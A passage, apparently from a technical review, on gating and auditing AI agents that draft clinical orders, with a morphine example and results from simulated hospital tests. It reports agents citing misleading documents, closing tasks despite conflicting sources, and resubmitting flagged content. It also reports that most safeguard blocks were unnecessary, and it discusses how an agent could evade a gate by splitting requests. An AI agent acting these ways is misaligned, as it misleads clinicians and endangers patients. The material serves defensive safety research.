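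The same method would work for AI drafts. The hospital could add wrong drafts for fictional patients to a reviewer's queue and block the software from sending them to the pharmacy. If the reviewer caught 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. The planted errors have to be as subtle as real ones, or the estimate will be too high.

The least-tested design is asynchronous sign-off, where a physician approves an AI-drafted plan later without seeing the patient. The closest evidence comes from studies of clinical notes and patient messages. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions are harder to spot than mistakes in the text. *A scoping review of studies on secure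 messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always had to edit them. A physician who signs a plan for a patient they never met can compare it only with the record, without the memory of the visit that helps a clinician check a note.

### A worked example

Suppose a pharmacist catches 90% of wrong morphine drafts when working out the dose from the chart alone, but only 50% after seeing the AI's dose. As in the earlier calculation, 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong.

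| Review | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| One pharmacist, who sees the AI's dose first | 10 | 10 |
| Two pharmacists, who both see the AI's dose first | 15 | 5 |
| One pharmacist, who works out the dose first | 18 | 2 |

Five times as many errors reach patients when the pharmacist sees the AI's dose first as when it is hidden. Adding a second pharmacist helps less than hiding the dose, even generously assuming that the two pharmacists' mistakes are unrelated. It would take four pharmacists who had seen the AI's dose to do better than one who hadn't. To match the effect of hiding the dose, the vendor would have to cut the share of wrong drafts from 2% to 0.4%.

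Having the pharmacist work out the dose before seeing the AI's helps less if some errors can't be found in the chart. If five of the 20 wrong drafts are wrong because of facts nobody recorded, such as an earlier bad reaction to morphine, neither kind of review will catch those five. About six or seven errors would reach patients when the pharmacist works out the dose first, and 12 or 13 when the pharmacist sees the AI's dose first.

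The pharmacist could also work out the right dose, then abandon it after seeing the AI's. To prevent this, the software could hold the order whenever the two doses differ by more than a set amount, until the pharmacist and prescriber settle the difference. This takes longer than approving a draft, so a hospital would probably reserve it for drugs like morphine, where the cost rule easily justifies the extra time.

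## Combining the checks immediately before the action

A pharmacist who works out the morphine dose from the chart may catch the patient's kidney injury but has no reason to know that the prescriber stopped working at the hospital yesterday. The credentialing office knows that the prescriber left but doesn't know about the kidney injury. Just before the order leaves the EHR, a gate has to combine what they know into one decision.

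### The gate as an algorithm

For a high-risk order, a gate could follow these steps:

1. Declare the action. The software writes down the exact order (patient, drug, dose, interval, quantity and signer) and gives it a unique identifier.
2. Collect the evidence. For each condition on a fixed list, the software gets an answer from whoever is responsible for that fact, such as the laboratory for kidney results.
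3. Verify the evidence. The software confirms that each answer came from the right source, concerns this order and is recent enough.
4. Apply the policy. Rules written in advance turn the answers into a verdict, and a missing answer counts as a failure.
5. Act on the verdict. The software carries out the order, returns it for revision, escalates it to a named person or refuses it.
6. Write the record.

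The software has to save part of the record before it acts. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that saves the approval and the evidence behind it first. If a hospital recorded everything after the action, a crash could leave the pharmacy with a prescription that is missing from the hospital's log.

The rules in step 4 should be ordinary code instead of another language model, so that the same answers always produce the same verdict. They still need testing, and before a rule can block anything in ClinGuard, Wu and colleagues require test cases it must catch, cases it must let through and cases it must leave undecided. An undecided result never counts as approval. For a kidney rule, the test cases might be a patient with a kidney injury, one with a normal result from this morning and one with no recent test.

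### Signed statements from independent sources

Salfeld-Nebgen proposes a detailed way to collect and verify the evidence, modelled on how institutions already control doctors, judges and financial officers. A hospital requires certain facts to be in place before a doctor can act, but it doesn't monitor how the doctor thinks. Similarly, the AI agent can make any plan but has no power to carry out high-risk actions.

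The agent tells a central service, the hub, what it wants to do. The hub returns a random identifier for that request and a list of the attestations required. The agent then contacts each source, which checks one condition and signs its attestation with a private key. The agent carries the attestations back to the hub but can't forge or edit them, because it doesn't have the keys.

Each attestation contains the source's name, the request identifier, an expiry time and the finding, and the signature covers all four. If the agent changed an expiry time from 12:05 to 13:05, the signature would no longer match. If it reused an attestation from another patient's request, the identifier would not match the current request.

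The hub checks every signature against a public key it already holds, then the identifiers and expiry times, and then whether any attestation is missing. If any check fails, the hub rejects the request. Otherwise, it applies its policy, which permits only the actions it lists. If the policy permits the requested action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a pass that covers only that action.

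Salfeld-Nebgen's clinical example is a prescription for a controlled drug. The agent needs attestations from the EHR, a drug-interaction service and a service that checks DEA registrations. The policy permits the prescription if

- the interaction service has cleared the drug;
- the DEA registration is valid;
- the patient is at least 18;
- for a controlled drug, the registration covers the drug's legal category; and
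- for a patient transferred from elsewhere, a signed receipt shows that the release of the patient's earlier records has already gone through.

The morphine prescription would probably pass this policy, because the patient is an adult and the departed doctor's DEA registration is still valid. The policy doesn't check kidney function, the doctor's permission to practise at the hospital, the guideline or the model version, and it doesn't require a human to look at the case. It is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on who writes the conditions. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the design enforces whatever policy it has, right or wrong.

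The paper lists several other limits. The hub can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true, so a false statement can pass the check if a key is stolen or a source is careless. An agent could also break a harmful goal into steps that each satisfy the policy, for instance by requesting several small supplies of morphine instead of one large one. The hub covers only actions that someone has classified as high-risk. Collecting attestations also takes time and engineering work, which may be too much for routine orders.

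A fact can also change after the source attests to it. The expiry time only limits this risk, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends short windows or a second check for facts that can change abruptly. Short windows need accurate clocks. US rules for controlled drugs, in eCFR's *Electronic prescription application requirements*, allow a prescribing application's clock to be up to five minutes off official time. If the gate's clock were five minutes slow, a five-minute attestation would last ten minutes.

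Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept but reports no measurements of how well it works.

### ClinGuard's five gates

ClinGuard relies less on outside signatures. Its software runs each proposal through five gates in a fixed order, comparing it with a frozen snapshot of the patient's data and a versioned set of rules. The last column of this table shows how the morphine draft might fare.

| Gate | What the software checks | Morphine draft |
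|---|---|---|
| Scope and permissions | Whether the agent may use this patient's data and propose this kind of action | Passes if nobody has closed the departed doctor's account |
| Evidence | Whether every claim points to a source | Passes, citing yesterday's kidney test and the old guideline |
| Pathway and policy | Whether the required steps are complete and nothing is prohibited | Fails if the rules require a kidney test from today |
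| Completeness and consistency | Whether the order has every field and no contradictions | Not reached |
| Risk and accountability | Whether the order has a named owner and the necessary signatures | Not reached |

The sequence stops at the first failure. If someone can fix the problem, the verdict is "revise" and includes instructions. A prohibited action gets a veto, and the case goes to a named person. In a worked example from Wu and colleagues, an agent tries to refer a patient to a nursing facility without a mandatory screening form. ClinGuard returns the referral for revision and drafts a task for staff to complete the form.

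Stopping at the first failed check saves work, but it can hide other problems. A doctor might correct the morphine dose, resubmit the draft and only then learn that a pharmacist has to confirm it. It would be better to check permissions first and then run all the clinical checks together, so that the doctor gets one full list of problems.

Permission checks should come first because reading a record is itself an action. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), a study of medical agents working with synthetic records, warns that an agent may have read more than it needed even if its final answer contains no private information. Its recommended controls include an independent gate that screens the agent's data requests when their purpose has to be inferred from free text.

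Wu and colleagues have built the gate sequence, the decision record and the audit log, and run them on archived data. Only the pathway for placement in a nursing facility has working rules. Discharge to the patient's home, which would cover the morphine prescription, is a planned extension. They have specified but not built the connection that would write approved orders into a commercial EHR, partly because vendors restrict such access. No proposal reached approval in their bench tests, so the path from approval to execution is untested. They plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals, starting in a shadow mode that records verdicts without acting on them.

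### A register of what each tool is for

An agent can assemble a well-documented order using an AI tool that was not designed for that kind of patient. To prevent this, the Clinical Harness, a control layer that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps a register with a card for each AI capability. The card states the capability's intended patients, inputs, units, known failures and validation evidence. The harness blocks any tool without a card and any request outside what the card allows. If the card for a morphine-dosing tool covered only adults with normal kidney function, today's test result would put the patient outside its scope, and the harness would block the request even if the recommended dose looked sensible.

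Xu and colleagues also set out what should happen when tools give conflicting recommendations. If the dosing tool recommends 10 mg of morphine and a kidney-risk tool recommends avoiding morphine, the harness would send the conflict to a clinician instead of averaging the two answers or picking the more confident one. The hospital would decide in advance which outputs are mandatory and whether one tool's output can override another's.

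The register would also help with updates. A change to a model, its instructions or its knowledge base would create a new version of the tool, and the hospital could look up which other tools depend on that tool before releasing the new version. This architecture is still only a proposal. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with nine tools for osteoporosis care, which they describe as specifications rather than validated products.

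### The morphine prescription at 10:15

Suppose the hospital has built a gate that combines these ideas. The patient is 74, and the draft recommends 10 mg of oral morphine every four hours, following version 1 of the pain guideline. At 9:00 this morning, the personnel office reported the doctor's departure. The age column shows the time since someone last measured or confirmed each fact, not since the gate looked it up.

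| Condition | Source | Answer | Age | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function is normal, as the draft assumes | Laboratory results | No, today's test shows an injury | 4 h 15 min | Revise |
| The patient takes no other sedating drugs | Medication list | None listed | 3 days | Pass |
| The patient has never reacted badly to morphine | Allergy list | Nothing listed | 3 days | Pass |
| The guideline is the current version | Publisher's website | No, version 2 has replaced it | Under 1 min | Revise |
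| The hospital has tested this model version | Version label on the draft and the September test report | No, the version is new | 3 h | Refuse |
| The dose is below the hospital's maximum | Fixed rule | Yes | 9 months | Pass |
| The signer has a state licence and DEA registration | State board and DEA | Yes | 10 h 15 min | Pass |
| The signer may practise at this hospital | Credentialing office | No, since 17:00 yesterday | 1 h 15 min | Refuse |
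| A pharmacist has worked out the dose independently | Pharmacist | Not yet | None | Escalate |

The gate applies the strictest verdict, so it refuses the draft. It sends the full list of failures to the colleague who has taken over the patient's care. That doctor can ask for a new draft from the model version that the hospital tested in September, if the vendor still runs it, or write a prescription without the AI. Version 2 of the guideline recommends a different drug for anyone with a kidney injury, so the new prescription shouldn't be for morphine. It gets a new identifier and goes through every check again.

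The refusal applies only to this draft. The patient still needs pain relief, and someone has to be responsible for providing it. The ward team should also review any morphine the patient is already getting in hospital, since the kidney result matters for that too.

Some of the checks that passed give less assurance than they seem to. "Nothing listed" means only that nobody recorded a bad reaction. Nobody had updated the maximum-dose rule, so it allowed a dose that is too high for a 74-year-old under version 2. The check on the signer's hospital permission would also have passed if the personnel office hadn't reported the departure until the afternoon, which the revocation delay allows.

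### What each check would miss on its own

Almost any of the checks would have stopped the original draft because it has so many faults. A draft with a single fault is more dangerous because only some of the checks can detect it.

| If the hospital checked only this | This draft would get through | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient's record is current | 10 mg for a 74-year-old with healthy kidneys, based on version 1 of the guideline | Comparing the guideline with the publisher's version |
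| Whether the guideline is current | Version 2's dose for healthy kidneys, although today's test shows an injury | Repeating the search for kidney results |
| Whether the hospital has tested the model | The tested model's dose, based on yesterday's kidney result | Repeating the search for kidney results |
| Whether the signer has authority | The original 10 mg draft, signed by the doctor who has taken over | Any of the clinical checks |
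| Whether a pharmacist agrees with the dose | The right drug and dose, signed by the doctor who has left | Checking with the credentialing office |

The checks overlap, which helps when one of them fails. If the software's search for kidney results fails, a pharmacist who opens the chart may still see the injury. But the overlap helps only if the checks draw on different information. If today's result never gets from the laboratory's system to the EHR, the software and the pharmacist will both have only yesterday's normal result.

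### One approval for one exact order

Suppose a pharmacist approved the morphine draft at 7:20 after independently calculating a dose of 10 mg, which fitted the only kidney result then in the chart. The laboratory posted the abnormal result at 7:30. At 10:15, the draft is unchanged, so its digest still matches that of the approved version. But the approval is no longer valid, because it relied on the earlier kidney result.

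An approval therefore has to cover the version of the record as well as the patient and the dose. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a log entry showing that someone approved an action doesn't identify what they approved or which rules applied at the time. In their design, the approval includes digests of the draft and of the evidence on the reviewer's screen, along with the policy version. Just before the action, a small program compares the approval with the pending order. Only that program has the credential needed to send the order, so the agent can't skip the comparison.

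If the reviewer edits a draft, for instance by changing 10 mg to 5 mg, the record stores digests of the original, the edit and the result. The program sends only the result.

US prescribing rules provide some protection after signing, since changing the dose cancels the prescription. But the eCFR's list of details the prescriber must review doesn't include laboratory results. If a new kidney result arrives between signing and transmission, the prescription stays legally valid, so the hospital has to add its own check for new results.

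*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes the same problem with payments. Someone approves payment of an invoice, and the company then blocks the vendor. The invoice has not changed, but the approval no longer counts. A hospital could likewise cancel the approval of a recommendation when a new allergy is entered in the patient's record.

Even a change that looks safer needs a new approval. In *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), for example, approval to refund 40 doesn't cover a refund of 30. A lower dose of morphine could leave the patient in severe pain, and the pharmacist may have chosen the dosing interval to suit the original dose.

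An approval should also work only once. If the network fails just after the software sends an opioid prescription and the agent tries again, the pharmacy could receive two prescriptions. *Beyond Approved Actions* and Wang both recommend marking the approval as used before sending anything, so that the second attempt fails. But if the software crashes between those two steps, the approval is used and no prescription is sent. Someone then has to call the pharmacy before issuing a new one. US rules allow a printed prescription after a failed transmission, but it has to name the original pharmacy and state when the transmission failed, which makes duplicates easier to spot.

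A hospital might want approvals ready in advance, since staff usually plan discharges hours ahead. Wang tested this approach with 4,800 file uploads to a cloud service. With up to 32 uploads running at once, preparing the approval early cut the 95th-percentile time for the final step from 334 to 10 milliseconds. The whole process took longer on average because each approval then waited to be used. In a hospital, the patient's condition could change during that wait, so the gate still has to repeat the clinical checks at the end.

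Repeating every check with a human before every dose would exhaust the staff. Bindschaedler and colleagues let software reuse an earlier human decision if the policy is the same, the relevant facts match exactly and the reviewer's credentials still meet the requirement. Each reuse gets its own record. For example, a pharmacist's approval of the 6:00 dose could cover the 10:00 dose unless there was a new kidney result, sedating drug or allergy.

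Their evidence comes from replaying 271,035 records of code review, translation and writing assistance, so it shows only that the method is feasible. The design assumes one decision-maker at each gate, so an order that needs approval from both a prescriber and a pharmacist would need two gates in a row. A hospital also has to confirm who gave each approval, which Gerlach and Fischer's prototype device gateway doesn't do.

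### Emergencies and outages

Refusing an order can also harm the patient. Penn Medicine describes a trial of an alert that came close to blocking orders for warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. The trial randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians. Those who got the new alert did not reorder the drug within ten minutes 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group. After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had their treatment delayed. These percentages measure orders rather than bleeds, so they don't show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused.

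Technical failures will also stop good orders if the gate fails closed. If an order needs responses from ten sources, and each source works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, at least one will be down about 1% of the time, or 87 hours a year. ClinGuard authorises nothing if it can't confirm the policy version, reach its checking component or write to its log. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals would need a contingency plan for such failures.

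When a gate loses contact with a source, it can't check whether a fact has changed. Wang lists three options: accept the risk of outdated information, refuse the action, or rely on a promise from the source that the fact will hold until a certain time. No laboratory can promise that a patient's kidneys will keep working, but a credentialing office could promise that a doctor's permission to practise will hold, for instance by agreeing to give an hour's notice before withdrawing it. Such notice would be a bad idea for a doctor suspended as dangerous.

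When a check isn't working, refusing the order (failing closed) makes sense if the expected harm from a wrong order, p·L, is greater than d, the harm from waiting until the check works again. Here p is the chance that the order is wrong and L is the average harm if it is. The figures below are invented, except p and L for morphine, which match the earlier calculation.

| Order during an outage | Expected harm of acting unchecked (p·L) | Harm from an hour's wait (d) | What the gate should do |
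|---|---|---|---|
| Naloxone for a patient who has stopped breathing | 1% × $1,000 = $10 | $1,000,000 | Never delay it |
| Antibiotic for suspected sepsis | 2% × $20,000 = $400 | $5,000 | Let a clinician override |
| Morphine to take home | 2% × $500,000 = $10,000 | $200 | Fail closed |

In practice, p will be higher during an outage than on an ordinary day, because the missing check would have removed some of the wrong orders. This could make refusing the better choice in a close case, but it wouldn't change any of the rows here.

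If the laboratory connection fails at 7:00, the gate won't receive today's kidney result, but it can detect that the result is missing. The morphine patient is still in the hospital, so the gate can hold the discharge prescription while someone phones the laboratory.

An emergency override lets a clinician proceed without a check and records that they did. Only a person, not an AI agent, should be able to use it. It should cover one order for one patient and require the clinician to sign in again and give a reason. It also seems sensible to limit overrides to checks of facts that a clinician can judge. For example, a doctor can reasonably decide to give an antibiotic before a kidney result arrives. But if the signer has left the hospital, an override shouldn't restore their authority, because another doctor can place the order.

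A gate that fails closed blocks any order it can't check, but staff who can't wait may bypass it, for instance by borrowing a colleague's login. The hospital then has neither the check nor an accurate record. An override at least keeps the exception visible, but staff may come to use it habitually, as they have with drug alerts.

Later review keeps overrides from becoming routine. The software should run the skipped check as soon as the source is working again, because the patient may still be taking the drug. If it finds a problem, it should alert the clinician in charge at once. Someone other than the person who used the override should then read the case, perhaps by the next working day. The hospital should also count overrides by rule and by tool. Xu and colleagues propose that repeated overrides could lead to an AI tool being restricted or suspended. In ClinGuard, a threshold that staff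 override too often goes back to shadow mode until clinicians have reviewed it.

If the log is down, an urgent order shouldn't have to wait for it. Staff can write the details on paper or in a local file and add them to the log later, with the times of both the action and the entry.

### What to record

eCFR's rules set a minimum for controlled drugs. Each audit entry has to contain the date and time, the type of event, the person responsible and whether the action succeeded. The application has to prevent changes to these entries and keep them for two years. That is enough to find out who signed a prescription, but not why the gate let it through. A fuller record would let an investigator repeat the decision.

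| Part of the record | Entry for the morphine draft |
|---|---|
| Request | Identifier, patient, drug, dose, interval, signer and a digest of the draft |
| Software | Version of the model, its configuration and the gate |
| Access | Each search the agent made, with its time and purpose |
| Evidence | Each answer, its source and signature, the date of the fact and the expiry time |
| Rules | Policy version and the result of each rule |
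| Human judgements | The pharmacist's own dose, any edits, and the reason for any override |
| Verdict | Refused at 10:15, with all five failures |
| Outcome | Whether the pharmacy received an order, and any later harm |

The access row follows a recommendation in *Accessed, never disclosed* to log the purpose and task behind each of the agent's tool calls. ClinGuard's record also lists the alternatives the agent considered and why it rejected them. This could help an investigator, although a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

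The outcome needs its own row because permission to send an order doesn't prove that anyone received it. Wang keeps the request, the approval, the gate's decision and the evidence of what happened as four separate records.

ClinGuard protects its log with a hash chain. Each entry includes a digest of the entry before it. If eₙ is the content of entry n and H is a method such as SHA-256, the digest of that entry is

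hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Suppose entry 50 records a dose of 10 mg, and someone changes it to 5 mg after an overdose. The digest of entry 50 changes, so it no longer matches the copy stored in entry 51. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate entry 51, then entry 52, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole system could do that, or could delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. Wu and colleagues therefore sign each entry and require the hospital to publish the latest digest regularly to an outside witness. They also call for storage that nobody can overwrite and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. If the hospital publishes a digest at noon every day, nobody can rewrite the morning's entries that afternoon without creating a mismatch with it. An insider with the signing key could still rewrite them at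 11:00 without being detected, unless the storage or the read-only copy revealed the change.

A hash chain can show that someone changed an entry later, but not that the entry was true when it was written. If a pharmacist clicks "confirmed" without opening the chart, the chain will preserve that false confirmation. The chain also can't reveal an order that bypassed the gate, because that order has no entry.

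The hospital can find such problems only by comparing the log with records that the gate doesn't produce. It could ask the pharmacy for all of last month's opioid prescriptions from the hospital and look for any without a matching log entry. It could compare the kidney results in the log with the laboratory's files. It could also check in the EHR whether the pharmacist opened the patient's results before clicking to confirm.

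## What tests of automated checks have found

Researchers have begun to test gates like this one, so far in simulated hospitals. The most detailed test comes from Charité, Berlin's university hospital. In October 2026, Eminovic and colleagues had six AI agents write radiology documentation under three levels of safeguards and counted how often a serious false or unsupported statement reached the record.

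### The Charité radiology simulation

The agents had three tasks. They recorded scan findings and which doctors knew about them, drafted the radiology section for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment), and updated the status of recommended follow-up scans. The researchers prepared 48 scenarios with invented patients, 16 for each task. For 43 of these, they also made a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. In one such version, a transfer letter listed a collapsed lung on the left, while the department's own report listed it on the right.

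Each of the six agents attempted all 91 variants once at each of the three safeguard levels, for a total of 1,638 attempts, or episodes.

| Safeguards | What the software checked before each entry |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | The agent's role, the format of the entry and whether it concerned a single patient |
| Rules | The same, plus 11 fixed rules |
| Rules and AI checker | The same, plus a language model's judgement of whether the sources supported the entry |

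Five of the 11 rules concern sources. Every clinical statement must cite a source that exists in the cited version, is accessible to the agent, belongs to the same patient and examination, and is current unless the agent marks it as historical. Another five rules compare the agent's claims with the hospital's data, for example to check whether anyone documented a phone call about the finding. The last rule rejects any claim about status that has no check.

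The AI checker was Gemma-4-31B, running on the hospital's own computers. It read the proposed entry and every document the agent could open. It looked for overstated certainty, wrong negations, wrong timing (such as "new" for an old finding) and unresolved contradictions. At the end of the task, it also looked for omissions. When an entry failed a check, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry up to twice.

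In one episode, a CT scan had shown an unexpected blood clot in the patient's lungs, and nobody had told the referring doctor. The agent, GLM-5.3, recorded this correctly but added an X-ray finding from the previous day that staff had already reported by phone. A reader could have concluded that the doctor also knew about the clot. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the X-ray finding and asked for someone to call the doctor about the clot. The same agent never asked for this call when it ran with permissions only.

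A program that didn't use a language model scored the episodes by comparing each entry with a reference that three radiologists had agreed on. Errors that could have immediate consequences for the patient, such as recording the wrong side for a finding that needs treatment, counted as high-severity. Blocked entries didn't count as errors. No independent radiologist checked the program's scores.

### How many errors the safeguards stopped

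The table shows the share of episodes with at least one high-severity error, averaged across the six agents, with 95% confidence intervals for the overall figures.

| Safeguards | All variants | Without a misleading statement | With a misleading statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7 to 26.2) | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| Rules | 16.7% (11.0 to 22.3) | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| Rules and AI checker | 13.2% (8.0 to 18.4) | 8.3% | 17.4% |

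Together, the rules and the checker reduced the share by 6.2 percentage points (confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. The rules alone reduced it by 2.8 points, but the interval includes zero (from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 0.5). The rules did show a benefit in a second statistical model of the same data (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.65 to 0.96), so the evidence for them is borderline. Adding the checker to the rules reduced the share by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3).

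This pooled analysis was exploratory. The researchers had planned to analyse each agent separately, and for single agents all of the overall intervals included zero. The combined benefit of both safeguards remained when they left out any one agent.

The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Even with both safeguards, GLM-5.3's rate was 14.6%, twice Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate without them. But another Claude model helped draft the scenarios, which may have given Claude Sonnet 5.5 an advantage.

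### Why wrong statements got through

In most cases, the agents had read the misleading document and treated it as true. They opened the document in 83% of the episodes that included one, about as often when they avoided a high-severity error (507 of 612) as when they made one (135 of 162). For 156 (58%) of the 268 high-severity errors in written statements in these episodes, the agents cited the misleading document as a source. MiniMax M3 was an exception and often made its errors without opening the document.

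Checks of source, version and patient can't catch this kind of error. Suppose an agent wrongly records a collapsed lung as being on the left and cites the transfer letter. The entry passes every check because the letter exists, is the current version and belongs to the correct patient, but a surgeon relying on it could still operate on the wrong side. The morphine gate would have the same weakness if another clinic's letter wrongly stated that the patient's kidneys had recovered.

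A justified block didn't always fix the problem. A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block. In some of these, the agent deleted only the claim the software flagged and resubmitted the misleading content.

Fifty-five percent of the high-severity errors arose when the agent reported the task as complete, for example without asking about two documents that disagreed. Eminovic and colleagues therefore suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source and having a person confirm before an agent closes a task.

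### The burden of unnecessary blocks

With both safeguards on, the software blocked 595 entries in 546 episodes. Only 191 of them (32%) would have contradicted the radiologists' reference.

| | Number | Per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Justified blocks | 191 | 35 |
| Unnecessary blocks | 404 | 74 |
| All blocks | 595 | 109 |

A reduction of 6.2 percentage points across 546 episodes means about 34 fewer episodes with a high-severity error. The software therefore made about 12 unnecessary blocks for each episode in which it prevented such an error. Given the confidence interval, the true ratio could be from about 8 to 25.

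Unnecessary blocks didn't lower the agents' success rate, which went from 60.1% with permissions only to 64.9% with both safeguards, a difference that could be chance. The agents were told why an entry was blocked and could try again, and no patient or doctor was waiting. In a hospital, staff might have to resolve some of these blocks. At 1,000 similar tasks a day, there would be about 740 unnecessary blocks, which would take about 25 hours of staff time at two minutes each. Revisions by the agent also take time. Qwen3.8-27B's average time per episode rose from 348 to 481 seconds, not counting the checker's time.

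A blocked agent can also avoid an error by leaving the work undone. In the collapsed-lung scenario, the safeguards unnecessarily blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent then sent a query and finished without a high-severity error, but the summary never reached the record.

With the rules alone, about half of the unnecessary blocks (63 of 125) came from the rule that rejects any status claim without a defined check. These blocks result from failing closed, and a hospital could reduce them by writing the missing checks.

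Using a stronger checker didn't help when the researchers replaced Gemma-4-31B with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for two of the agents. The new setup blocked 135 entries instead of 240, and a similar share of the blocks were justified (28%, compared with 32% before). High-severity errors went from 16.1% to 18.2% of episodes, a difference of 2.1 points with an interval from −4.3 to 8.4.

Eminovic and colleagues think the remaining errors come from misleading content that looks well supported, which a more capable model would also accept. That is plausible when nothing else in the record contradicts the content, but less convincing for the collapsed lung, because the checker could read the department's own report. With one run and two agents, the interval is also consistent with a modest benefit.

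### Rules written from a safety policy

Fixed rules look much more effective in other tests, mainly because those tests define errors differently. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested "symbolic guardrails", which are rules in ordinary code that reject an agent's action. They used MedAgentBench, a public set of 300 tasks in a simulated health record, such as looking up results and ordering drugs. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so they had AI models draft one with 88 rules. They judged that code could enforce 34 of the 57 rules relevant to the agent, and they coded 23 of those 34.

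Without the guardrails, GPT-5 broke at least one of the 23 rules in 23% of ordinary tasks and in 62% of tasks in which a simulated user tried to talk it into a violation. With the guardrails, both rates were necessarily zero, because the code that defined a violation also blocked it. The Charité study instead used a radiologists' reference that was separate from the rules, so an entry could pass every rule and still count as an error.

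In Hong and colleagues' test, GPT-5 completed 67% of tasks with the guardrails and 59% without them, probably because each refusal came with an explanation that the agent could use to correct its action. An agent that used more general tools completed 64%, and the difference between that and 67% could be due to chance. Ten of the rules that the researchers left uncoded required medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. An automated check on morphine orders would need rules of this kind.

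Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had an AI model turn the same 88-rule policy into code. They then replayed recorded MedAgentBench runs to see which the code would have blocked. The code blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to the record, including 85 of 86 ordinary runs that had already passed Hong and colleagues' guardrails.

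A block rate this high is not evidence of safety, because a gate that refused every order would have scored 100%. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing anything, so many of the blocked orders may have been clinically right. Mondl and colleagues, who work at the software company Sondera, didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

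### AI judges and planted errors

Researchers can test whether a check detects errors or just flags a lot of work by comparing its verdicts on correct work and on the same work with a mistake added. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with 193 correct MedAgentBench runs and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Six AI models and a rule-based checker then judged the correct and faulty runs separately. The table shows how many errors the rules caught and how many a majority of the judges caught.

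| Planted error | Rules | Majority of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types of error | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the errors, because they tended to miss different ones. Adding more judges helped much less, because the judges largely made the same mistakes.

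Judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer wrongly flagged 56% of correct runs and couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record's responses, they flagged about 6% of correct runs. Showing them the agent's reasoning reduced their detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points, perhaps because a confident explanation made the wrong value look right. A hospital should therefore give a checker the source data and consider withholding the agent's explanation.

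Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found that in nine of them, the AI judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses in the most severe category, even though it was adapted for medicine, while the other five judges caught all nine.

### Checks for unreliable hospital systems

An agent can also go wrong because a hospital system returns old data, another patient's results or nothing. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated such faults and tested MedGuard, software that checks what the agent reads and writes. Across nine model configurations, MedGuard raised the success rate under faults by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on tasks that each model could complete when no faults were simulated.

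MedGuard was particularly good at preventing duplicate orders. In 60 cases where the connection failed after an order had gone through, retrying the order produced 51 duplicates with one model. MedGuard searched the record before repeating the order and produced none. But when the simulated record was slow to show new orders, the four models tested with MedGuard failed in all 60 cases.

More completed tasks didn't always mean fewer harmful changes. Among 202 faulty cases that required a change to the record, the number with a forbidden change, such as an unnecessary order, fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B.

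In another set of tasks, MedGuard eliminated forbidden changes by Qwen3.5-9B but cut its successes under faults from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed, so the agent kept repeating the same invalid request. Hong and colleagues' guardrails gave a reason for each refusal, and their agent completed more tasks.

### Comparing false-block rates

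These tests differ in what they count as an error, and also in how they report good actions that a check wrongly stopped.

| Test | Agent's task | What counts as an error | Good actions wrongly stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminovic and colleagues, rules and AI checker | Writing radiology entries | An entry contradicts the radiologists' reference | 68% of blocks were unnecessary |
| Ghafouri, AI judges with the full record | Retrieving data and placing orders | One planted mistake | About 6% of correct runs |
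| Hong and colleagues | Retrieving data and placing orders | Breaking one of 23 coded rules | Not reported |
| Mondl and colleagues | Retrieving data and placing orders | Breaking any of the generated rules | Not reported |
| Zhan and colleagues, one model and task set | Acting on data from another source | A wrong answer, a missing change or a forbidden change | 56 of 125 tasks completed without MedGuard failed with it, though no system had a fault |
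| *Accessed, never disclosed* | Requesting patients' identities | The task doesn't require them | 0% to 1.3% of necessary requests |

The 68% and the 6% have different denominators. The 68% is the share of blocks that were unnecessary, and the 6% is the share of correct runs that a judge flagged. If a check catches a share s of faulty actions and flags a share f of correct ones, and a share p of all actions are faulty, the share of its warnings that are real is

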